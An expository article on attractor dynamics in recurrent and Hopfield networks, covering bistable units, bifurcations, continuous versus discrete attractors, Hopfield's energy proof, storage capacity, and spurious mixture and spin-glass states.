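# Attractor states in recurrent and Hopfield networks, and whether they can represent discrete objects and actions

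## Stable states, basins and what "discrete" means

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple units. Each unit holds a number, its activity, and passes that number to other units through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so a unit's activity at one moment helps determine its own activity a little later. Such a network can keep changing even while its input stays constant. Under some conditions, the activity settles into one of a limited number of patterns and returns to that pattern after a small disturbance. These patterns are called attractors, and theorists have used them since the 1970s to model memory, perception and decision-making.

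Units in most of these models take graded values, but people and animals often deal with separate items, such as objects, words, or a choice between left and right. Attractors seem like a natural way for graded units to represent such items, and the subject here is whether they do. Three claims are easily confused: that a network has stable states, that those states mean something, and that later processing uses them as separate items. Evidence for the first does not settle either of the others.

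### States and where they lead

A network's state, or activation pattern, is the list of its units' activities at one moment. For three units it might be (0.2, −0.7, 0.9). These numbers are the coordinates of a point in state space, which has one axis per unit. As the activities change, the point moves. The weights and the update rule together determine which way and how fast it moves from each position, so we can work out what the network will do by following the point's path.

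At some points the arrow has no length. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and it can be stable, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind, and "attractor" means that here unless stated otherwise. (Other attractors are loops that the activity travels round for ever, called limit cycles, or chaotic sets on which it never repeats.)

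Each attractor has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the network ends at that attractor. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that the basin's size depends on the update rule, the noise and the other patterns in the network, as well as on the stored pattern itself.

### One unit that excites itself

The smallest useful example has a single unit with a connection back onto itself:

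dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx)

Here x is the unit's activity and dx/dt is its rate of change. The term −x is a leak that pulls the activity towards zero. The term tanh(wx) is the feedback. The weight w multiplies the activity, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. A fixed point is any value of x where the leak and feedback cancel, so that x = tanh(wx).

When w is below 1, the feedback is too weak to offset the leak. For example, if w = 0.5 and the unit starts at 0.5, the feedback supplies 0.245 and the leak removes 0.5, so the activity falls. The activity also moves toward 0 from any other nonzero starting value, so 0 is the only fixed point and its basin is the whole line. Eventually the activity retains almost no information about where it started.

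When w = 2, the feedback at x = 0.1 is 0.197, nearly twice the leak, so the activity rises. It also rises at 0.9, where the feedback is 0.947. At 1.2 it falls, because tanh can never exceed 1. The two terms balance at about 0.96 and, by symmetry, at about −0.96. Zero is still a fixed point, but it is unstable, because small deviations from it grow roughly in proportion to e^t. Small deviations from either of the other two points shrink roughly as e^(−0.83t), so both are stable.

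Starting values of −0.01 and +0.01 therefore end up 1.9 apart, while starting values of 0.01 and 1 end up in the same place. Graded activity produces two discrete outcomes even though the equation contains no step or threshold. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) proved the matching result for a unit that updates in separate time steps. The unit has one stable point for feedback strengths up to 1 and two above that, with the basins meeting at 0.

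Their proof requires the input to stay within a limited range, because the two stable points coexist only there. In the continuous-time unit with w = 2 and a steady input v added inside the tanh, both stable points exist only while v lies between about −0.53 and +0.53. If the unit starts at −0.96, an input of 0.4 shifts it to about −0.87, and it returns when the input ends. An input of 0.6 removes the lower stable point. If that input lasts long enough, the activity rises past zero and the unit settles at +0.96 after the input ends, so its state records the direction of the last strong input.

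Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, built a version with two units that excite themselves and inhibit each other. While one unit is silent, the other's activity has a boundary at 50 Hz (spikes per second), below which it dies away and above which it climbs to 100 Hz. The circuit has three stable states, with the first unit active, the second active, or neither. A brief pulse of current can move it into a different state, where it stays after the pulse ends.

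### How weights create and destroy stable states

The change between w = 0.5 and w = 2 happens at exactly w = 1, where the fixed point at 0 loses its stability and two new stable points emerge from it. These start close together, at about ±0.37 for w = 1.05, and move apart to ±0.66 for w = 1.2. If w is lowered again, they merge and vanish. This kind of qualitative change is called a bifurcation.

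Learning changes a network's weights, so it can create and destroy attractors. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, observed this in a network of 81 units and 3,240 distinct weights as it trained on six random patterns. At the start the network had one attractor, at the origin. Early in training that point split as in the one-unit example, and further bifurcations soon raised the count from two to four and then to eight. Later, at time 200 of a run lasting 6,000 time units, they found only two. One pattern gained its own attractor and then lost it. By the end the six patterns had five attractors, with two patterns sharing one. Training on a second set of six random patterns gave each pattern its own attractor.

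### Lines and rings of stable states

Stable states can form a continuous line instead of being isolated points. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two units that inhibit each other. Each unit's activity moves towards 1 minus the other's, or towards 0 if that is negative. When the two activities add up to 1, neither changes, so (0.3, 0.7), (0.31, 0.69) and every state on the line between them are fixed points. A disturbance that changes the sum decays in proportion to e^(−2t), but one that changes only the split between the units is permanent.

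A line of stable fixed points is a continuous attractor. So is a ring, which suits a quantity such as the direction an animal is facing. Isolated stable points are discrete attractors. A continuous attractor can hold any value along its length, but noise in that direction accumulates and makes the stored value drift. Khona and Fiete give the variance of the drift as proportional to KT/N, where K is the number of dimensions of the attractor, T the elapsed time and N the number of neurons, so larger networks drift more slowly. A discrete attractor keeps correcting small errors, but it also erases small differences between inputs.

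The distinction between discrete and continuous attractors is less sharp than their definitions suggest, because even small changes to the weights can destroy an exact continuous attractor. In the two-unit example, strengthening the inhibition by a tenth breaks up the line, and the activity then drifts slowly towards one of two discrete states, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Weakening it by a tenth makes the activity drift to a single point in the middle. Ságodi and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron ring model and found that the ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, some stable and some not. A "ghost" of the attractor remains, a line or ring along which the activity moves very slowly. If a task needs a memory to last ten seconds and the drift takes a thousand, the broken ring works as well as an exact one.

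Whether a network counts as discrete depends partly on how long one observes it. It can also depend on experience. *Continuous or discrete attractors in neural circuits?* (2007) describes a model in which the same network develops either continuous or discrete attractors, depending on how often different stimuli occur. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, regard both kinds as idealisations and think that real neural circuits probably lie somewhere in between. That seems the sensible default assumption, and it means that one has to measure how discrete a given circuit is.

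### Five tests

There is no standard checklist for calling a representation discrete, so the five tests below are working ones. The dynamical tests are based in large part on the criteria that Khona and Fiete apply to brain circuits.

1. The states are separate. Between two stable states lies a region where the network does not come to rest. The gap has to be in the network's own dynamics, because an observer can always impose one: *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (2017) describes how one can cut the state space of any dynamical system into cells and read its path through them as a string of letters.

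2. The network corrects small disturbances. Push the state a little in any direction and it comes back. A continuous attractor passes only for pushes off the line. Passive recording is weak evidence here. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, which infers an attractor from a model fitted to neural recordings, names experimental perturbation as the definitive test.

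3. The outcome switches sharply at a boundary. Change the input by small steps and the final state stays nearly the same, then jumps. Experiments on rats' memory for places have produced both a jump and a gradual shift, as Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain*, report.

4. The state outlasts its input. Otherwise the input may be holding the activity in place, and the separateness may belong to the input. Persistence alone is not enough, since lines and rings persist as well.

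5. Later processing uses the state as the same item in different contexts. Whatever reads the state should treat it as one thing, whichever input produced it and whatever task it now serves. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, a theoretical proposal about the brain, describes symbols in similar terms, as categories decoupled from the sensory signals they came from, which the brain can carry from one region to another and combine with other symbols.

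The first four tests concern the network's dynamics, so an experimenter could in principle run them without knowing what the network is for. The fifth concerns how the network's state is used. The self-exciting unit with w = 2 passes the first four, but on its own it represents nothing. When it receives inputs, its state carries information about the last strong push. The fifth test also requires downstream units that respond to that state. Suppose one responds only to the sign of x, while another responds to the difference between −0.87 and −0.96 during a weak push. The first treats the state as an item and the second treats it as a quantity. An experimenter who measured only the self-exciting unit could not tell which kind of downstream unit it had.

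A label that later computations use as a single item need not be an attractor. Khona and Fiete note that a network without loops can clean up a noisy input and retrieve a long-term memory in a few steps. Many later computations might treat a label computed this way as the same item, even though it was never a stable state.

### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, and the form of the explanation depends on whether the states that matter are discrete or continuous. If they are discrete, a researcher can hope to list them, find out what each one represents, and map which inputs move the network from one to another. If they are continuous, the researcher has to find the right axes and work out how position along them affects behaviour. Discreteness also affects intervention experiments, because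 a small push to the activity may have no lasting effect while a slightly larger one may change everything that follows. An experimenter who tries only small pushes could therefore wrongly conclude that the activity does not matter.

Essex and colleagues, who present their study as a response to the "black box" problem, observe that the weights of a recurrent network hold information about all its memories at once, and that no one can read an individual memory from them. Individual memories appear as attractors and basins, which researchers have to find by studying the network's activity.

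### A short history

Shun-ichi Amari showed in 1972 that a recurrent network can have discrete attractors, and William Little studied persistent states in a network of two-state units in 1974. Chen and colleagues call the central phenomenon of John Hopfield's 1982 paper a rediscovery. Dehghani agrees that recurrent networks and associative memory did not begin with Hopfield, but credits him with uniting a neural network, a physical system and a memory in one model, and with using an energy function to prove that it settles. The energy function assigns each state a number that the update rule never increases. In 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural ...".

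## How a Hopfield network makes stored patterns stable

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that people could search by content. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the whole entry, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". A recurrent network can do this if the entry is one of its attractors. The fragment supplies the starting state, and the network settles into the full entry. The difficulty is finding weights that make the desired states stable, since a designer can't set the attractors directly.

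### Units, weights and updates

The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the algebra simpler.) Every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself. The weight J_ij is the strength of unit j's influence on unit i. Weights are the same in both directions, so J_ij = J_ji, and J_ii = 0 because there are no self-connections.

A pattern is a list of N values, written ξ_1 to ξ_N. To store P patterns, one sets the weights by this rule, in which μ runs over the patterns:

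J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if their values differ. Storing another pattern means adding its contribution to the existing weights, without a training loop. Each weight depends only on the two units it joins.

The rule is called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are repeatedly active together. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, explain the idea through conditioning. If a second stimulus keeps occurring alongside one that already triggers a reaction, the cells for the second stimulus and for the reaction are active at the same time. The connection between them strengthens until the second stimulus can trigger the reaction on its own. Hopfield's version of the rule also strengthens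 the connection between two units when both are inactive, which Seung (2002), in *The Hopfield model*, counts among its "weird features".

During recall the weights stay fixed. One sets the units to the cue and then updates them one at a time, in random order. The unit whose turn it is adds up its input,

h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j

where s_j is the current value of unit j. The unit takes the value +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its old value if the sum is zero. Hopfield chose random, one-at-a-time updates because he saw no evidence that the brain has a clock that keeps all its neurons in step.

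The all-or-nothing step in this rule distinguishes the model from earlier associative memories, which were linear. Given a cue made of 60% of one stored item and 40% of another, a linear memory returns a blend in the same proportions, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield's network will most probably return the whole of the first item. *Learning About Learning* (2026) emphasises that the step function forces a decision. The function acts on each unit separately, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the network will settle, but Hopfield's energy function shows that the units can't keep switching one another's states for ever.

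### Why the updates must stop

The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j

with the sum running over all pairs of different units. A pair joined by a positive weight lowers the energy when its two values agree, and a pair joined by a negative weight lowers it when they differ. The ½ is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Physicists already used the same expression for the energy of a magnet, in which each atom behaves like a small compass needle that its neighbours turn one way or the other. Hopfield knew this well, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

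Now let one unit update from s to s′ while the rest stay as they are. Only the terms that contain this unit change. Each of its connections appears twice in the sum, and because the weights are symmetric the two appearances are equal, which cancels the ½. Together these terms come to −s × h. The input h does not itself change, because the unit has no connection to itself. The change in energy is therefore

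ΔE = −(s′ − s)h

If the unit keeps its value, the energy stays the same. If it flips, s′ has the same sign as h and s′ − s = 2s′, so ΔE = −2|h|, which is negative.

Every flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. Because it has only 2^N possible states, the flips must eventually stop. The network is then at a fixed point, a state where no unit's input disagrees with its value.

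The proof holds for any symmetric weights, including random ones, so it shows that the network settles but not where. Where it settles depends on the weights, which the Hebbian rule sets from the stored patterns.

### Stored patterns as low points

The overlap of the current state with pattern μ is m^μ = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i. It is 1 when the two are identical, 0 when half the units match, and −1 when every unit is reversed. Putting the Hebbian weights into the energy gives

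E = −(N/2) Σ_μ (m^μ)² + P/2

The constant P/2 is there because the squared overlaps include each unit paired with itself, and the energy leaves those pairs out. It is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the updates. The first term makes a state's energy lower the more strongly the state overlaps with a stored pattern.

The same substitution works for the input to a single unit:

h_i = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ m^μ − (P/N) s_i

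Near pattern one, m¹ is close to 1, so the first term of the sum pushes unit i towards its value in that pattern. The terms from the other patterns, called crosstalk, may push the unit the same way or the opposite way. A network with a single stored pattern has no crosstalk and recovers the pattern from any cue with more than half its units correct. With many patterns, crosstalk can outweigh the first term, which limits how many patterns a network can store.

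### Eight units and two patterns

A network of eight units is small enough to work through by hand. The two patterns below match at four positions and differ at the other four, so their overlap is zero, which makes them orthogonal. The cue is pattern one with its first unit flipped.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern one | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
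| Pattern two | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Cue | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Input to the unit | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Unit 1 has the same value as unit 3 in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2/8, or 0.25. It has the opposite value to units 6 and 8 in both patterns, so those weights are −0.25. It matches each of the remaining four units in one pattern and differs from it in the other, so the two contributions cancel and those weights are 0.

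The cue has an overlap of 0.75 with pattern one and −0.25 with pattern two. Unit 3 is at +1 and units 6 and 8 are at −1, so each contributes +0.25 to unit 1's input, for a total of +0.75. Unit 1 is at −1, so it flips back to +1 when it is updated. The energy falls by 1.5, from −1.5 to −3, which is twice the input and consistent with the formula.

The other seven inputs in the table already have the same sign as the units that receive them. No other unit changes, whatever the order of updates. Once unit 1 has flipped, every unit receives an input of size 0.75 with the correct sign, so the network stays at pattern one.

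A network this small has only 256 states, so one can check them all. The only stable states are the two patterns and their mirror images, in which every sign is reversed. From any other state, the network reaches one of these four within four flips. For 156 of the 256 starting states, which one it reaches depends on the order in which the units update.

Flipping units 1 and 3 of pattern one gives a state whose final pattern depends on the update order. Its overlaps with patterns one and two are 0.5 and −0.5, so it is two flips from pattern one and two flips from the mirror image of pattern two. Among units 1, 3, 6 and 8, the network returns to pattern one if unit 1 or 3 updates first, and it ends at the mirror image of pattern two if unit 6 or 8 does. With random updates, some starting states therefore do not belong to any single basin, and one can give only the probability of each outcome.

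Larger networks tolerate more damage to a pattern. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, which reduced its overlap with the original to 0.44. The network recovered the pattern exactly.

### Graded units

All this could be an artefact of the units. If each one can only be on or off, the network has no in-between states to settle in, and it is no great surprise that its stable states are separate. Real neurons and electronic amplifiers have graded outputs, and they respond with a lag. Neurobiologists and circuit engineers doubted that real circuits would behave like the model, as Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, acknowledged. He replaced the on-off units with graded ones. With capacitances and resistances set to 1, his equation is

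du_i/dt = −u_i + Σ_j J_ij V_j + I_i, with V_i = g(u_i)

Here u_i is the unit's internal potential, V_i its output, I_i a constant external input, and g a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh. The self-exciting unit dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx) is the one-unit case, with u = wx.

The new energy function has three parts:

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij V_i V_j + Σ_i ∫₀^{V_i} g⁻¹(v) dv − Σ_i I_i V_i

The first term is the old energy with graded outputs in place of ±1, and the last term accounts for the outside inputs. The middle term comes from the leak, the −u_i in the equation. The inverse function g⁻¹(v) is the potential a unit needs to produce the output v, so the integral is zero at zero output and grows as the output moves away from zero.

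Hopfield chose this integral because its slope with respect to V_i is exactly u_i. If the weights are symmetric, the slope of the whole energy with respect to V_i is then −du_i/dt. Multiplying each slope by the rate at which V_i changes, and adding up, gives

dE/dt = −Σ_i g′(u_i) (du_i/dt)²

Since g always rises, g′ is positive, so no term on the right-hand side can make the energy increase. The energy stops falling only when every unit has stopped changing. It also has a lower limit, so the network comes to rest and cannot oscillate or behave chaotically.

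For the single self-exciting unit, the energy near V = 0 is roughly ½(1 − w)V². When w is below 1, this is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. At the bifurcation, where w = 1, the bottom of the bowl goes flat. When w is above 1, the energy has a hump at zero and a valley on each side, one for each stable state.

If g is very steep, the graded network also has the same stable states as the on-off network with the same weights. The outputs of all the units define a point inside a cube with one dimension per unit, and these stable states lie at its corners. As g becomes less steep, they move inward. In Hopfield's two-unit example, with weights of 1 and a steepness of 1.4, they are at about (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, −0.57). As g flattens further, the stable states disappear one at a time until only one is left, with every output at zero. The number of discrete states therefore depends on how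 sharply the units respond, as well as on the weights. Dehghani's simulation of 120 graded units with four stored patterns settled at an overlap of 0.966 with the right pattern, close to a corner but not at it.

On-off units are therefore unnecessary in large networks too, provided that the feedback is strong enough.

### What the proof needs

The proof for on-off units depends on symmetric weights. Without them, the energy change when a unit flips depends on the average of two sums, one over its incoming weights and one over its outgoing weights, but only the incoming sum determines whether it flips. A flip can therefore raise the energy. The smallest example has two units, A and B, where A copies B and B takes the opposite value to A. From (+, +), B flips, then A, then B, then A, which takes the network through all four of its states and back to the first, so none of them is stable.

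Hopfield also simulated 30-unit networks with random asymmetric weights. Most runs soon reached a stable state, and 50 runs with the same weights would all end in one of two or three states. Occasionally a run alternated between two states or wandered chaotically, but the wandering stayed close to one state. He also took Hebbian weights and deleted one direction of every connection. Errors became more common, but the network still had stable states near its memories. He argued that without symmetry, one part of the energy change behaves like random noise, while the other part still lowers the energy.

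That result may not hold for large networks. *On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks* (Hwang, Folli and colleagues, 2018) describes random networks whose units all update at once. It measures symmetry on a scale where 1 means fully symmetric weights and 0 means that the weights in the two directions between units are unrelated. Above about 0.5, the networks mostly have fixed points and two-state cycles. Below it, the activity is chaotic, and the length of a typical cycle grows exponentially with the number of units. At any value below 1, the time a network takes to settle also grows exponentially with its size. These findings don't contradict Hopfield's, because the networks store no patterns and use a different update rule, but 30 units are too few to reveal such exponential growth.

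The question matters for brains because their wiring is not symmetric. One reason is that cortical neurons generally either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026, *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*). When an excitatory neuron and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs, and an energy function may not exist. Montanari and colleagues give a condition under which an asymmetric network is sure to settle, but it guarantees exactly one resting state for each constant input, and such a network cannot hold several memories at once. The evidence that asymmetric networks can still work as memories comes mainly from simulations and modified models. Horner and Kühn, who call full symmetry "rather unrealistic", report that models without one or another of Hopfield's simplifications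 behave much as the original does.

Cycles can also be useful. Hopfield added asymmetric terms to make his network step from one stored pattern to the next, but he could not get sequences of more than four states. *Beyond Fixed Points* (Kumar, Khina and colleagues, 2026) shows how to design asymmetric networks that hold enormous numbers of long cycles. Groups of units are arranged in rings, and each group takes on the majority value of the group before it. Rings of 3, 4 and 5 groups, for example, can together take 60 steps to repeat. Because of the majority vote, a large network returns to a cycle even after noise flips almost half its units at random. The proof covers only networks whose units all update at once.

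Hopfield's proof doesn't hold when all the units update at once, even if the weights are symmetric. For example, if the eight-unit network starts again from pattern one with units 1 and 3 flipped, units 1, 3, 6 and 8 all have inputs that oppose their current values. If one of them flips first, that flip determines the values the other three settle into. If all four flip together, their inputs also reverse, so they all flip back at the next step and the network alternates between two states for ever.

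A Hopfield network whose units all update at once either settles or alternates between two states. Bruck's *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) proves that simultaneous updating is a special case of updating one unit at a time, and *Multidimensional Hopfield Networks for clustering* (2023) uses the same idea for units with more than two values. The idea is to make two copies of the network, wired so that each unit receives input only from the other copy. Units within a copy no longer affect one another, so updating them together has the same result as updating them in turn. The energy proof therefore applies to the double network, which must settle. If its two halves settle in different states, the original network alternates between those states.

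Self-connections matter less, because the proof still holds if they are positive or zero. A unit with a strong enough negative self-connection would flip every time it was updated. Applying the Hebbian rule to a unit paired with itself would give a self-connection of P/N. This is positive, so the proof still holds, but it makes units less likely to change. In the eight-unit network it would raise the number of fixed points from 4 to 64, because many units' inputs would then sum to exactly zero.

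### Settling in the wrong state

When all the conditions hold, the network reaches a state that no single flip can improve, but this may not be the intended memory. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored memory, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Some memories were up to 20 times as likely to be reached as others. When the starting state differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network reached that memory 20% of the time, only twice the rate expected by chance.

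The 85% includes mirror images, which Hopfield counted among the network's ten intended states. The Hebbian rule makes a pattern's mirror image as stable as the pattern itself. The energy depends on the square of each overlap, so overlaps of −1 and +1 give the same energy. Reversing every unit also reverses every input, so if a state doesn't change under the updates, its mirror image doesn't either. A network that stores one pattern for "left" and another for "right" therefore has two more equally stable states with no assigned meaning.

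The basic network also has no way to indicate that a cue is unfamiliar. Even a random cue leads to some stable state, often a stored memory, and that final state does not show how poor the match was. Hopfield addressed this by giving every unit a threshold that its input must exceed before the unit switches on. In his version with unit values of 1 and 0, cues that resemble none of the memories are then likely to end in the state with every unit off, which indicates that the cue is unfamiliar.

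## How many patterns fit, and which unintended states appear

The two patterns in the eight-unit example were orthogonal, so neither disturbed the recall of the other. Random patterns are only nearly orthogonal. In a network of N units, two of them typically have an overlap of about ±1/√N, or ±0.03 for 1,000 units. One overlap of that size does no harm, but each additional pattern adds another, and eventually their combined effect outweighs that of the pattern the network should be recalling.

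### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose the network is exactly at pattern one. Multiply the input to unit i by the value the unit has in that pattern, so that a positive result keeps the unit where it is and a negative result flips it. In a large network this gives

ξ_i¹ h_i ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_j ξ_i¹ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j¹

where μ runs over the other patterns and j over the other units. The 1 is the signal from pattern one, and the rest is crosstalk. If the patterns are random, the double sum has about PN terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its variance is therefore about PN. Dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N², which leaves P/N, the load α. Crosstalk has a typical size of √α, so 14 patterns disturb a network of 100 units as much as 140 patterns disturb a network of 1,000.

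A unit flips when its crosstalk is below −1. Crosstalk follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many small terms, so the chance of a flip is the area under the curve more than 1/√α standard deviations below the mean, where α is the load. This chance is 0.08% at a load of 0.1, 0.36% at 0.138 and 1.3% at 0.2.

In this calculation the error rate rises smoothly, with no jump at 0.138, so the limit depends on how many errors one accepts. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) accept an error rate of 0.5% and get 0.14N, but they call that threshold arbitrary. A threshold of 0.1% would give about 0.10N and 1% would give about 0.18N, so the 0.14N estimate is close to the true limit mostly by luck.

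The estimate also covers only the first update. Once a few units have flipped away from pattern one, the signal is weaker. Crosstalk from other patterns caused those flips, so the new state is slightly more similar to the patterns responsible. This increases the crosstalk and can flip more units.

### Where the limit of 0.138 comes from

Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out where this feedback ends, using methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. Their *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) describes the theory in detail. For a network without noise, Dehghani gives the result as three equations:

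m = erf(m / √(2αr))

C = √(2/(παr)) e^(−m²/(2αr))

r = 1/(1 − C)²

Here m is the overlap between the stored pattern and the state the network settles into. The crosstalk variance is now αr instead of α, so r measures how much the feedback amplifies it. C measures how strongly the units respond to small changes in their inputs, and is large when many units are close to flipping. The function erf comes from averaging over the bell curve. In the first equation, each unit receives a signal of strength m plus crosstalk of variance αr, and the resulting proportion of correct units must give the same m.

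At a load of 0.1, the solution has an overlap m of about 0.998 and an r of 1.04, so feedback hardly matters. At 0.138, m is about 0.97 and r is about 1.5, which means feedback has increased the crosstalk variance by half. Roughly 1.5% of the units are wrong, more than four times the simple estimate. At slightly higher loads, the equations have no solution with a large overlap. The stable state near the stored pattern disappears abruptly, while it is still about 97% aligned with the pattern.

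The limit is exact only for very large networks. Hopfield's run with five patterns in 30 units had a load of 0.17 patterns per unit, above the limit, and still mostly ended in stored memories. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found in simulations that the overlap with a stored pattern does not drop to zero above the limit, although recall has too many errors to be useful.

The derivation relies on replica symmetry, a simplifying assumption about the structure of the energy landscape. Relaxing it moves the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Rigorous proofs have not reached that figure. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) lists lower bounds that mathematicians have raised from 0.056 to 0.113. The value 0.138 is still well supported, because different methods of calculation and simulations agree on it.

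### Capacity depends on what counts as success

The limit of 0.138N allows a few wrong units in each recalled pattern. If recall must be perfect, the limit is lower and no longer proportional to N. With P patterns stored, the chance that a given unit is wrong falls roughly as e^(−N/2P). For one chosen pattern to have no wrong units, that chance must be below 1/N, which gives a limit of N/(2 ln N). For every pattern to be perfect at once, it must be below 1/(NP), or roughly 1/N², which halves the limit to N/(4 ln N). *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) gives both limits. Writers often quote them without saying which condition applies.

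| Requirement | Number of patterns | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit correct in every pattern | up to N/(4 ln N) | 36 |
| Every unit correct in one chosen pattern | up to N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| A stable state close to each pattern | up to 0.138N | 138 |
| Stored patterns have the lowest energy of all states | up to about 0.05N | 50 |

The last row concerns whether the stored patterns are the deepest valleys in the energy landscape. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* reports that at loads between about 0.05 and 0.138, each stored pattern still has its own valley, but deeper valleys exist elsewhere. A network that starts near a stored pattern and only moves downhill never reaches the deeper valleys, so recall works. But if noise can push the network out of valleys, the network will in the long run spend most of its time in the deeper ones, which do not correspond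 to memories.

All four limits apply to the Hebbian rule. Krotov and Hopfield note that a modified rule, which removes the correlations between stored patterns, raises the capacity to N patterns. The modified rule is less simple than the Hebbian rule, which just adds each new pattern's contribution to the weights.

### Mixture states

Crosstalk limits how many memories are stable. The weights also make other states stable, even when the number of stored patterns is well below capacity. The energy, −(N/2) Σ_μ (m^μ)² apart from a constant, can be low when more than one overlap is large.

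Take three random patterns and give each unit the value that it has in at least two of them:

s_i = sign(ξ_i¹ + ξ_i² + ξ_i³)

This state differs from pattern one only where patterns two and three both disagree with pattern one, which happens at a quarter of the units. The other three-quarters match, so the overlap with pattern one is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. By symmetry, the overlap with each of the other two patterns is also 1/2. The energy is −(N/2) × 3 × (1/2)² = −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern.

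The mixture is stable although its energy is higher. Ignoring crosstalk from the remaining patterns, the input to unit i is ½(ξ_i¹ + ξ_i² + ξ_i³). Its size is 3/2 where all three patterns agree and 1/2 where they split two to one. In both cases it has the same sign as the majority, so no unit flips. A mixture of two patterns would not be stable in this way, because half the units would receive an input of zero.

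Mixtures can outnumber memories. Reversing the sign of any of the three patterns in a mixture gives another valid mixture, so each trio produces eight. Ten patterns form 120 trios, so a large network that stores them has 960 three-pattern mixtures, compared with ten memories and their ten mirror images. Mixtures of five or more patterns add to the total.

Mixtures are also more fragile than memories. In a mixture, three-quarters of the units have an input of 1/2, while at a stored pattern every unit has an input of 1. Half the margin can withstand about a quarter of the crosstalk variance, which suggests that mixtures disappear at about a quarter of the load limit for memories, 0.138, or about 0.035. In the full theory, the limit for mixtures is about 0.03. A network at a load of 0.1 therefore has no stable mixtures, although it holds more memories than a network of the same size at a load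 below 0.03.

Noise also removes mixtures. Suppose each unit sometimes takes the value opposite to its input, with a frequency set by a noise level T. With few stored patterns, the network's overlap m with a recalled pattern then obeys m = tanh(m/T). This is the fixed-point equation of the self-exciting unit with 1/T in place of w, so memories exist only while T is below 1. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky showed that mixtures are stable only when T is below 0.46, so between 0.46 and 1 only the memories are stable. A designer who wants only the stored items to be stable can set T in this range, but one who wants new combinations of stored items might prefer to keep the mixtures.

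### States that resemble no stored pattern

Other unintended states overlap with each stored pattern about as little as a random state would. Physicists call them spin-glass states, after alloys in which the magnetic atoms pull one another in conflicting directions and freeze into a disordered arrangement. In a Hopfield network, each unit in such a state agrees with its total input, but that input is the sum of small contributions from many patterns.

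A great many spin-glass states exist alongside the memories, even at low loads. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) cites results showing that the number of energy minima in a Hopfield network grows exponentially with the network's size, while the number of memories grows only linearly. At loads above about 0.05, some of the spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories.

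Above 0.138 patterns per neuron, the energy landscape still has separate minima, and the network settles into one and stays there. An overloaded network has many of these stable states, perhaps more than a working one. But the states do not identify stored items, and two cues for the same item could lead to different states. Finding many attractors is therefore poor evidence that a network represents many things.

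### Correlated patterns

Nearly all these results assume that the network stores random, independent patterns, but real items resemble one another. Similar patterns have overlaps much larger than 1/√N, and Burns and Fukai (2023) note in *Simplicial Hopfield Networks* that a network can hold fewer of them. Neighbouring memories merge, so the network cannot retrieve them individually.

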